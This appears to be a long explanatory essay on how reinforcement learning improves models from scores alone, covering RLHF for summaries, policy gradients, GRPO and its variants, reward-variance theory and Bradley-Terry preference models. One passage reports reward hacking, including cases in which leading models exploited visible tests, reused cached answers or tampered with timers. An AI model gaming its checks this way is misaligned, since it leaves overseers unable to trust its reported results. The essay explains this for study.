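# Reward signals that guide learning without specifying what success is

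## What does it mean to guide learning without saying what success is?

In the children's game of hot and cold, one player hides an object and the other looks for it. The hider calls "hot" when the seeker gets closer and "cold" when the seeker moves away. The seeker doesn't know where the object is, but finds it by doing more of whatever came just before "hot". The hider does have to know where it is, because, as *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) points out, a caller who didn't know couldn't tell near from far.

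Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that, roughly, scores a computer system's attempts at a task and trains the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In chess, scoring is easy because the rules determine who won. No such rule exists for a good summary or a helpful answer, but developers still train language models to produce both, using scores that rank some attempts above others. People often describe this as learning without specifying success. That description is fair, but it can mean several different things.

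### A training loop for summaries

A *policy* is the learner's rule for producing actions or outputs. In a language model, it is the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. A *reward* is a number that training uses to make an output more or less likely. It can come from a *verifier*, which checks the output against a fixed standard of correctness, such as the known answer to a sum, or from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate the output.

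*Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an early OpenAI project that shows how the parts fit together. The task was to summarise Reddit posts.

1. The researchers took a language model that had learned from internet text and trained it to reproduce the short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts.
2. They showed people a post with two summaries and asked which was better. About 80 contractors did this work, for an hourly wage that didn't depend on how many summaries they got through.
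3. They trained a reward model on those choices. It takes in a post and a summary and puts out one number, and the fitting procedure pushes that number higher for the summaries people preferred.
4. They let the policy write summaries, scored each one with the reward model, and adjusted the policy towards the high scorers. This ran for a million rounds, one summary per round. A *KL penalty*, which is a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the model in step 1, kept it from straying too far.

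A model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), outperformed one about nine times its size that had only imitated people. The contractors also preferred its summaries to the ones Reddit users had written, which it had started out copying.

The models also learned a preference for length from the contractors' choices, though nobody had programmed it. The contractors tended to like longer summaries, and the models drifted to the longest length the setup allowed. When OpenAI corrected for length, the share of comparisons that its 6.7-billion-parameter model won against the human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%, so length explains some of the gain, but not most of it.

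OpenAI partly wrote down what a good summary is. It explained to the contractors what it meant by quality and monitored how often they agreed with its own researchers. But there was no rule that a program could apply to a summary to decide whether it had succeeded. The standard existed in the instructions and in people's heads, and training exposed the policy only to the standard's effects.

### Grades and corrections

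Steps 1 and 4 give different kinds of feedback. In step 1, the model is shown what to write for each post. Researchers call this *instructive* feedback, and it is the same whatever the model would have written by itself. In step 4, the policy gets a grade for what it did write, which is *evaluative* feedback. If a summary scores 2.1, the score doesn't show which sentence to cut or whether another summary of the same post would have scored 5.

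A learner that gets only grades has to try different things. If a policy wrote the same summary of a post every time, it would get the same grade every time, and no method for turning grades into changes (the usual one is the policy gradient) could use those grades to improve it.

Evaluative feedback carries less information than a good summary written by a person, but it often takes less effort to give. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. They add that qualities like tone, safety and creativity are hard to define by a single correct response.

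Their running example is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The label records only that choice, not whether the person made it because of the correct name or the sensible caution. The reward model has to infer the reason from thousands of other choices, and it may not be able to.

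### A unit test and two essays

Feedback can be purely evaluative and still contain a definition of success. Programmers use *unit tests*, which run a piece of code on a given input and check the output. A test for a function that sorts lists might input 3, 1, 2 and check for 1, 2, 3, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This reward only grades the attempt, since a failed test doesn't supply the corrected code. But somebody has still specified a *success condition*, which is a statement of what must be true for an attempt to count as a success.

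When a reader prefers one of two essays on the same subject, that choice is an *improvement signal*. It ranks one attempt above another without any success condition, so both essays might be bad or both might be excellent.

*UI-Mate* (2026), which trains models to operate software through its windows and buttons, has very clear success conditions. Each task comes with a starting state, a finished state and a small program that checks the state of the computer. The program must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on the finished one. An essay has no finished state to test against, so an equivalent check is hard to imagine. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) similarly argues that quality in writing tasks is either subjective or depends on several requirements at once, which a yes-or-no match can't assess separately. One project it covers, Writing-Zero, trains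 a reward model to compare pieces of creative writing in pairs.

Developers have good reason to use a verifier when one is available. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making the task checkable if at all possible, because a checking program gives the same score every time and takes almost no resources to run, while a reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can exploit. Many systems use both. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. The early stage used verifiers for maths and programming problems, and the final stages added example answers and human preferences to improve the model's language.

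However, a success condition can be wrong or too weak. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a program's true correctness from the reward it earns, because passing all the public tests is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, a "sorting" function that returns 1, 2, 3 for every list would pass the test above. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly in a way that the people who set up the reward did not want. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists cases, reported by the evaluation group METR, in which leading models exploited visible tests, used cached answers or interfered with the timer measuring them. Reward models have the same gap between what scores well and what people wanted, but it is harder to spot because there is no written condition to read.

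Some current methods fall between the essay and the unit test. According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers working on open-ended tasks such as clinical advice and creative writing have converged on *rubrics*, written lists of weighted criteria that a judge, often another language model, uses to score an answer. A 2026 version of the summary loop would therefore quite likely include one. In an example from *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a request has three requirements, one of which is to avoid the word "travel", and a reply that meets two of the three earns 2/3 instead of nothing. Each item is a small success condition, but the whole list doesn't define success for the task, since an essay can meet every criterion and still be dull.

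### Three claims in one phrase

"Without specifying success" could be a claim about the people who set up the training, about the score, or about the learner. These claims are easy to confuse because at least two of them are true in the summary case, but any one can be true while the others are false.

**The designer never wrote success down.** For a task with no exact checker, developers can prompt a language model to answer Yes or No to whether a reply satisfies the user's instruction. *Soft-SVeRL* describes this setup as a learned verifier. Nobody has spelled out what satisfying the instruction would involve, but the score still has a maximum of 1, given for a Yes. The policy could also still represent what a finished reply would look like, because the instruction is in its prompt.

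**The score has no value that means "finished".** *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, uses a grid of squares with one goal square. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, and the episode ends on arrival. A learner two squares away can walk straight there and collect 2 points. Or it can keep stepping forward and back, earning a point every two moves. After twenty moves it has 10 points and the episode is still running, so a learner that maximises this score has no reason to arrive. The designer used the goal's location to write the reward, but the score would favour pacing up and down even if the learner knew that location too.

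The other reward on the slides, by contrast, takes away 1 point per step until the learner reaches the goal. From two squares away, the best possible total is −2, which the learner can get only by taking the shortest route.

Published research has rewards of both types. Knox collected some from work on self-driving cars. One, from 2018, includes a point for reaching the destination beyond an intersection. Another, from 2019, adds points for speed and overtaking and subtracts them for collisions and lane changes, but has no term for reaching a destination. Its designers wrote every term by hand without specifying what a successful drive would be.

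Reward models that learn from comparisons belong with the open-ended scores. Liu and colleagues explain that, under the standard model of such comparisons, human choices determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit the same choices equally well, so no number can mean "good enough" unless someone sets a separate cut-off. In practice, developers decide how strongly to optimize against the reward model, and OpenAI found that doing so too strongly eventually made the summaries worse.

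**The learner has no representation of the end state.** The game of hot and cold fits only this meaning. The hider knows what success is and the game has a definite end, but the seeker doesn't know what success is until the game ends. A machine can be in the same position. In the grid with the 1-point penalty per step, the policy can be a table that lists one move for each square. Following the table leads to the goal by the shortest route, but no entry in it represents the goal.

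Not every learner that gets only numbers is like that table. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception, a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network learned from reward over 250 million moves, and its builders gave it no explicit model of how moves change the board.

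The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. These did far better than classifiers given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions tended to form paths from particular boxes to particular targets. The researchers could then steer the network into forming and carrying out a different plan by altering its internal activity directly. This step matters most because it shows that the network was using the plans, and that they weren't just a pattern picked out by the classifiers.

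It is unclear how far this result carries over to language models. In Sokoban, the targets are visible on the board from the first move, so the network only had to work out how to reach them. A model that writes summaries is shown no such targets. Still, the result means we can't conclude that a network doesn't represent a goal just because it was trained only on a score. To find out whether the summary model represents one, we would have to look inside the network, because the training loop doesn't settle the question.

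We still have to explain how a number alone can improve a policy, and what a reward model learns from human choices. We also have to ask whether such a score amounts to a goal, and whether the trained system adopts that goal as its own. Skilled people often get better at things they can't define, which may or may not be the same kind of learning.

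## How does a bare score make a learner better?

A policy can improve even when a score doesn't show what to change in a summary, because it can write several summaries and some will score higher than others. The standard way to use those differences is the *policy gradient*. Each training step samples some outputs from the policy, scores them, and subtracts the average from each score. It then raises the probability of the outputs that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest.

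### Where the direction comes from

Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to an output y, and r(y) for that output's score. The policy's average score is

J = Σ p(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over every possible output. Training can't alter the scores, so it has to raise J by changing the probabilities, which it does by adjusting the network's parameters. The *gradient*, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so

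∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

Nobody can add this up for a language model, which has far too many possible outputs. But by a standard rule for logarithms, ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇log p(y), and substituting that gives

∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y)

Each term now carries the weight p(y), so the sum is an average over the outputs that the policy produces. Training can estimate this average by drawing a few outputs, computing r(y) ∇log p(y) for each, and taking the mean.

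In this formula, ∇log p(y) is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make y more likely. It comes from the network and doesn't depend on the reward, which is a single number that multiplies it. Because the gradient acts only on the log-probability, the method works even when the reward can't be differentiated. *Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a model to make slides, relies on this. Its scores come partly from a program that parses web code and partly from a language model acting as judge, and no gradient can be calculated through either. The reward alone gives no direction, but each sampled output has its own, and the scores determine how much each one counts.

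If all the scores are positive, this formula pushes up the probability of every output in the sample, including the worst. This works on average because better outputs get bigger pushes, but with a small sample the update depends heavily on which outputs happened to come up. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* from each score, a number that doesn't depend on the output. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because probabilities always add up to 1, so giving every output the same score would, on average, not change the policy. The usual baseline is the policy's average score, and an output's score minus that average is its *advantage*.

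### Three drafts

Suppose a policy can write only three drafts and has one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each. Raising a draft's logit makes that draft more likely and the others less likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in this simple case, the push on each logit is the draft's probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the average score. If the drafts have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores 2, 3 and 5, the average score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.9.

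| Draft | Probability | Score | Advantage | Push on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | 2.1 | 0.42 |

Adding these pushes to the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and the average score rises from 2.9 to 3.3. Draft B still scores 3, but that is now below average, so the next round will lower its logit. The procedure has no fixed pass mark and compares each draft's score only with the policy's current average.

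A real training run samples one draft at a time, without access to the whole table. If it samples draft C, with an advantage of 2.1, it raises C's logit by 1.68 and lowers the other two by 1.05 and 0.63. Sampling another draft would give different changes, but over many samples the changes average out to the pushes in the table.

Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, because the average also goes up by 100. This suits reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero. If the scores are instead divided by 100, to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the drafts keep their ranking, but the pushes also shrink a hundredfold, to −0.0045, 0.0003 and 0.0042. The policy then learns a hundred times more slowly unless something else makes up for it.

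A language model writes every summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the same parameters. It has no separate logit for each summary, so making one more likely also affects others. The full formula that Shang and colleagues derive has an extra term for this effect. Outputs that the policy represents in similar ways tend to become more or less likely together, which helps explain how scores for some summaries can improve summaries that nobody scored.

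### Judging progress before the end

In chess, the result comes only after the last move. If a player wins, a training method that uses only the result will reinforce every move, including the blunders. A *critic* makes it possible to judge moves sooner. It is a learned estimate, written V(s), of how much reward will follow from the current situation s.

When the learner acts, it receives some reward r (often zero) and arrives in a new situation s′. The *temporal-difference error* is

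r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms are the new estimate of how things will turn out, and V(s) is the old one. A positive error means that things are going better than expected.

If a win is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and γ is 1, then V is the estimated chance of winning. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after one move and to 0.8 after the next, and the third move wins. The errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. They add up to 0.5, which is the result minus the first estimate, so the critic has divided that difference among the moves that led to the win. If the third move had lost the game instead, its error would have been −0.8, and the first two moves would still have been credited with 0.1 and 0.2.

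Training uses the error both to move V(s) towards the new estimate and to adjust the policy so that the action becomes more or less likely. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a set of course notes, describes the error as an advantage signal with lower variance, meaning that it varies less from one attempt to the next. However, the signal is only as good as the critic. A chess critic that overvalues captured pieces would lead the policy to take pieces offered as bait until enough lost games had corrected the estimate.

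The critic learns from the same rewards as the policy. It predicts those rewards, whatever they measure, so it adds no success condition.

### Comparing answers within a group

A language model can have a critic too, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. But training this second model takes a lot of computation, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, so developers often prefer methods that don't need one. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a version of PPO that uses less memory. PPO is an older algorithm that normally uses a critic.

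In GRPO, the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes a good sentence in a below-average answer less likely, along with the rest of that answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of shrinking the scores. Suppose a group of ten contains draft A five times, B three times and C twice. The average is 2.9 and the standard deviation is about 1.14, so the advantages are −0.79, 0.09 and 1.85. If every score is a hundred times smaller, so is the standard deviation, and the advantages don't change. In a group of two, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so the advantages show only which answer ranked higher.

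However, dividing by the spread gives tiny gaps between scores the same weight as large ones. If a reward model gives eight equally good summaries scores of 2.101, 2.102 and so on up to 2.108, they get the same advantages as summaries that score from 1 to 8, and the policy may then learn from noise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a small spread can make gradients unstable.

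When all the scores in a group are identical, there is no gap to enlarge. This is common with verifiers, which often mark answers only right or wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that under GRPO the size of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G answers are right. With eight answers, that is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 if only one is right, and 0 if all are right or all are wrong. They calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

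Researchers disagree about whether to divide at all. Liu, Chen and colleagues object that dividing gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *What Broke & Why* makes the same complaint about a group that splits 7–1. The size of the odd answer's advantage in that group is about 2.6, compared with 1 for each answer in an even split. But the formula from Bay and Yearick implies that the 7–1 group still moves the policy less overall, with about two-thirds of the even split's effect if you divide and 44% if you don't.

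Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that GRPO's formula divides by the length of each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. This nudges the policy towards long wrong answers, even though length doesn't affect the verifier's score. OpenAI's summary models became biased towards length because of the contractors' choices, but the way the update is calculated can evidently also cause such a bias.

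Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions, so its advantage is just the score minus the group average. Up to a constant factor, this matches an older method called RLOO, or "leave one out", which compares each answer with the average of the *other* answers in its group. With either method, larger gaps between scores again produce larger advantages.

### When perfect ranking teaches slowly

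In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how much those gaps matter. They assume that a *ground truth* reward, unknown in practice, captures what people want. They ask how long a policy has to train on a reward model before its ground truth reward rises by a given amount.

A reward model's *pairwise accuracy* is the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the ground truth. Its *reward variance* is the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's average score for that prompt, with each output weighted by its probability under the policy. For the three drafts, the variance is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.41 = 1.29. Dividing every score by 100 doesn't change the accuracy, but it divides the variance by 10,000.

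The paper's first theorem sets a minimum training time for raising the average reward by a given amount. This minimum is a constant times the reward variance to the power −1/3, where the variance is measured at the start of training and averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the reward model's score and the ground truth reward. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum output length, and how sensitive the network is to changes in its parameters.

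Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. That didn't prove that training is slow, because a gradient can start small and then grow quickly, as when a ball rolls off a nearly flat ledge onto a steep slope. The new proof rules this out by showing that low variance also limits how fast the gradient can grow.

A minimum training time doesn't imply that high reward variance guarantees fast training. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, gives a partial guarantee. It proves that for the basic policy gradient, the expected improvement in the score is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The outputs only get better if the score is accurate enough.

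The second theorem of Razin and colleagues shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and a very inaccurate one that trains it much faster. The accurate model ranks every output correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. The inaccurate one gives the highest score to one good output and gets the order of almost everything else wrong. With 1,000 possible outputs, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. Training with it takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting policy's probability of producing that good output.

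The inaccurate model works because it is right about the one output that the policy needs to learn, and the order of the others hardly matters. The theorem shows only that such reward models exist, and a more general version shows that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning. Accuracy still helps to prevent reward hacking. It is also all that matters in *best-of-N sampling*, where the policy writes N outputs and the reward model picks one, without any training. A perfectly accurate model always picks the best of them, however small the gaps between their scores.

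The mathematics simplifies real training in two main ways. It assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples. The second theorem also assumes a *tabular* policy, which has a separate logit for every output, as in the three-draft example. Nothing such a policy learns about one summary carries over to a similar one.

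### What happened in the experiments

To test the theory on real language models, the researchers used RLOO to train a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers. The researchers used a reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training comparisons used the policy's own outputs. They made a sixth by multiplying the ground-truth scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking intact. Before training, they put all the rewards on the same overall scale.

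| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

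The version with shrunken gaps raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. This is partly because the researchers built it to give almost no signal on half of the prompts. GRPO would have enlarged those gaps again, because it divides separately for each prompt. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison with GRPO, so we can't tell how much of the slowdown would remain.

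For about the first full pass through the training prompts, one of the learned reward models improved the policy more than the unaltered ground truth did, as measured by the ground truth itself. The advantage disappeared with longer training, because the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a learned model, and could even fall.

Halfway through that first pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the ground truth. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the ground truth, while an average of variance and accuracy had the highest, at 0.94. But these figures come from only a few reward models, and one of them was designed to be accurate and slow, which makes accuracy look worse than it otherwise might.

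The reruns were also less clear-cut. In four that used a 1-billion-parameter policy, variance still correlated fairly well with the rise in the training score (0.66 to 0.94), but only at 0.26 to 0.41 with the true gain. These results are good evidence that higher variance makes a score rise faster, but much weaker evidence that variance alone predicts better outputs.

Multiplying all the scores by 100 fixes the problem in the three-draft example because we know the exact pushes. In practice, when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a small sample may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores multiplies the noise too. The researchers scaled up the rewards in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before.

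### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which outputs a policy is likely to produce, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. For example, a reward model might penalize invented facts heavily but give all accurate summaries almost the same score. A policy that invents facts in half of its summaries will get widely varying scores and learn quickly. If a policy almost never invents facts, nearly all of its summaries will get about the same score, so it will have little to learn from even if its summaries are badly written.

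The third theorem concerns two good outputs and two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different one of those outputs and the same low score to everything else. One policy often produces the first output and almost never the second, while another does the reverse. Each policy learns quickly from the reward model that favours the output it already produces, and arbitrarily slowly from the other, even if the two policies start out equally good.

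Razin and colleagues also tested this with four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and trained policies with up to about 3 billion. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to imitate UltraFeedback's answers, the largest reward model produced the highest true gain, 0.320, compared with 0.274 to 0.280 for the others. For a version of the same Llama model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, the largest reward model produced the lowest gain, 0.097, compared with 0.124 for the best.

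High variance could also be misleading. One of the four reward models, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy but was the least accurate on the policies' own outputs. Training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with it raised RM-Gemma-2B's own score by 0.583 but the ground-truth reward by only 0.094. Training with another reward model raised that model's score by about half as much (0.288) but raised the ground-truth reward by 0.167.

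When the researchers repeated the comparison with GRPO, the best reward model still varied between policies. They seem to have again sampled two answers per prompt, in which case GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards would have left only the ranking of the two answers. So variance probably isn't the whole reason a reward model suits one policy better than another.

### Getting stuck on a decent answer

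Training can stall even when the variance is high at the start. The push on an output is its probability times its advantage, so a common, fairly good output can get a bigger push than a rare, excellent one. Suppose the three drafts keep their scores of 2, 3 and 5 but now have probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. The average score is 2.52, so draft B gets a push of 0.235 and draft C only 0.025. As B becomes more common, nearly every draft scores 3, the variance falls close to zero, and learning almost stops.

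Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. In a simulation, they gave the best output a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy first settled on the mediocre output and stalled. When they wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1 as well, the policy moved directly to the best one, so the less accurate reward guided learning better.

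This matters for partial credit, such as giving a reply 2/3 for meeting two of three requirements. The same researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two requirements each. When the model already met one requirement much more often than the other, giving 0.5 for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only replies that met both could teach it both. When the model started out meeting the two requirements about equally often, either scheme tended to work well.

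In a test of 13 reward models, adjusting the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors unlikely to affect training generally made it better at predicting which models would train a policy well. But the adjusted measure's correlation with the policy's true gain stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

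## What does a reward model learn from human comparisons?

OpenAI trained a reward model to score summaries using people's choices between pairs of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that this method could work for tasks as complex as Atari games, and the reward models used to train chatbots developed from it.

### A backflip from 900 choices

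In one task, the researchers trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. No reward for backflips existed, and it is unclear how anyone would write one, so the researchers watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the robot and picked the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and do another.

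The training loop resembled the one for summaries, but all its parts ran at once. While the policy learned from the reward network's scores, people kept comparing new pairs of clips of the robot's recent behaviour, and the network kept learning from their judgments. People could prefer one clip, call the two equal or say that they couldn't compare them. Because the network could score any behaviour, people had to judge less than 1% of what the robot did.

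To measure how well this worked, the researchers also used tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as training on the real reward. Human choices were usually only slightly less useful than choices a program made by looking up that reward. The contractors who made the human choices had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per pair.

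Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the learner did better than one trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for getting closer to passing a car. In Qbert, the learner never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

Many of the simulations end when the robot falls over or the player dies, which could also have revealed the task by showing the learner what counts as failure. The researchers removed these early endings so that human choices were the learner's only guidance about what to do.

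The people comparing clips knew what a successful backflip looked like, but the researchers had never turned that knowledge into a formula. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

The researchers also had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them all at the start, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Those early comparisons showed only an untrained policy's play, and the reward model had captured only part of the real reward.

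### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

For a video clip, r is the sum of the rewards for each step. The difference in r between two clips predicts how often people will prefer one to the other, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

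Suppose people choose summary A over summary B 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, and the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If people choose B over C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is 0.41. The gaps add up, so A should score about 1.5 points above C and beat it about 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. If people preferred C to A, no set of scores could fit all three results.

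A network learns its scores by minimising a *loss*, which for each comparison is −log of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice. Reducing this loss pushes the chosen item's score up and the other item's score down. The size of the push is the probability that the network gave to the other choice. If the network gives A a 75% chance, the push is 0.25 towards A when the person picks A and 0.75 towards B when the person picks B. When people pick A three times out of four, these pushes cancel out, and the gap between their scores stays at 1.10.

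The size of a gap therefore depends on how often people choose the losing item. If everyone always picked A, the loss would keep falling however large the gap grew. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%.

A reward gap of 1.10 could mean that everyone finds A slightly better but sometimes wavers, or that three-quarters of people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap. Small gaps also lead to small updates, so a policy may be slow to learn about qualities that people disagree on, even if everyone cares about them a great deal.

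### Why no score means "good enough"

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. In language model training, the zero can differ from prompt to prompt, because people normally compare two answers to the same prompt.

For example, a reward model might score two answers to a medical question 2.0 and 0.9, and two poems 1.0 and 0.6. Subtracting 3 from the medical scores gives −1.0 and −2.1, and adding 5 to the poems' scores gives 6.0 and 5.6. Both sets of scores predict that people will choose the first medical answer over the second 75% of the time and the first poem over the second 60% of the time. But the first medical answer scores higher than both poems before the change and lower than both after it.

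A real reward model uses one network for all prompts, so it gives the responses to each prompt some overall level of reward, but the comparisons don't determine that level. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero partly for this reason. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a method for training robots from comparisons, treats the learned reward as a stand-in for the true one because many different rewards would lead to the same choices.

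This does no harm in training that subtracts each prompt's average score, but it matters when a developer wants to withhold answers below a certain quality or stop training once the answers are good enough.

### Adding two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues add the missing information by labelling individual answers as well as pairs. Their reward model gives each answer a mean score r and a spread s, which represents how much people's opinions of it vary. Including the spread makes the scores even harder to determine from comparisons alone. Adding a constant to every mean still doesn't change any prediction, and now doubling every mean and every spread doesn't either.

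Each answer is labeled by whether it clears a low threshold and a high one, which in effect sorts answers into "bad", "normal" and "good". In the model, opinions of an answer follow a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s, so the chance of clearing a threshold τ is Φ((r − τ)/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Its mean is 1, because it clears the high threshold half the time. Clearing the low threshold 84% of the time puts that threshold one spread below the mean, and the two are 2 points apart, so the spread is 2. If the answer cleared the low threshold 98% of the time instead, the mean would still be 1 but the spread would be about 1, so people would agree more about the answer.

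The paper proves that two thresholds are always enough to determine both numbers. It also proves that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the estimates approach the true values as the data grows, at a rate limited by the smaller of the two datasets (comparisons and threshold labels).

They then tested the method on four collections of comparisons in which people or AI judges had disagreed. After training on one of these, MultiPref, a plain Bradley-Terry model with 3 billion parameters picked the right answer in 71.7% of pairs on the RewardBench benchmark, and a version with thresholds did so in 80.4%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the plain model scored slightly higher, at 59.3% to 58.2%, although versions with thresholds generally did better after training on the other collections. As the researchers expected, a model with means and spreads but no thresholds did about as well as Bradley-Terry.

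However, the threshold labels came from another reward model or a language model rather than from people. That model scored the answers, and the researchers set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. "Good" therefore means roughly "in the top part of this collection, according to another model", so some answers would count as good even if all of them were poor. The plain models were also trained without those extra scores, so part of the improvement may come from having more information rather than from fixing the level. The mathematics would work equally well with human labels, and a real standard of quality would have to come from them.

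### Two clips with the same total

The Bradley-Terry formula for clips assumes that people compare the total reward inside each clip, known as the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this is often wrong. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second clip, even though it has the lower total because it includes the scrape while the first leaves out the crash.

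The researchers propose that people compare *regret*, which is how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V\*(start) − (reward in the clip + V\*(end))

where V\*(s) is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from situation s onwards.

In the grid where the learner loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, the best it can score from five steps away is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal. It has lost 2 points and can finish in 3 more steps, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In a second clip, it takes two steps away. It has also lost 2 points but has 7 steps to go, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial return is −2 in both clips, so the partial return model predicts that people will be split evenly, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the first clip 98%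 of the time.

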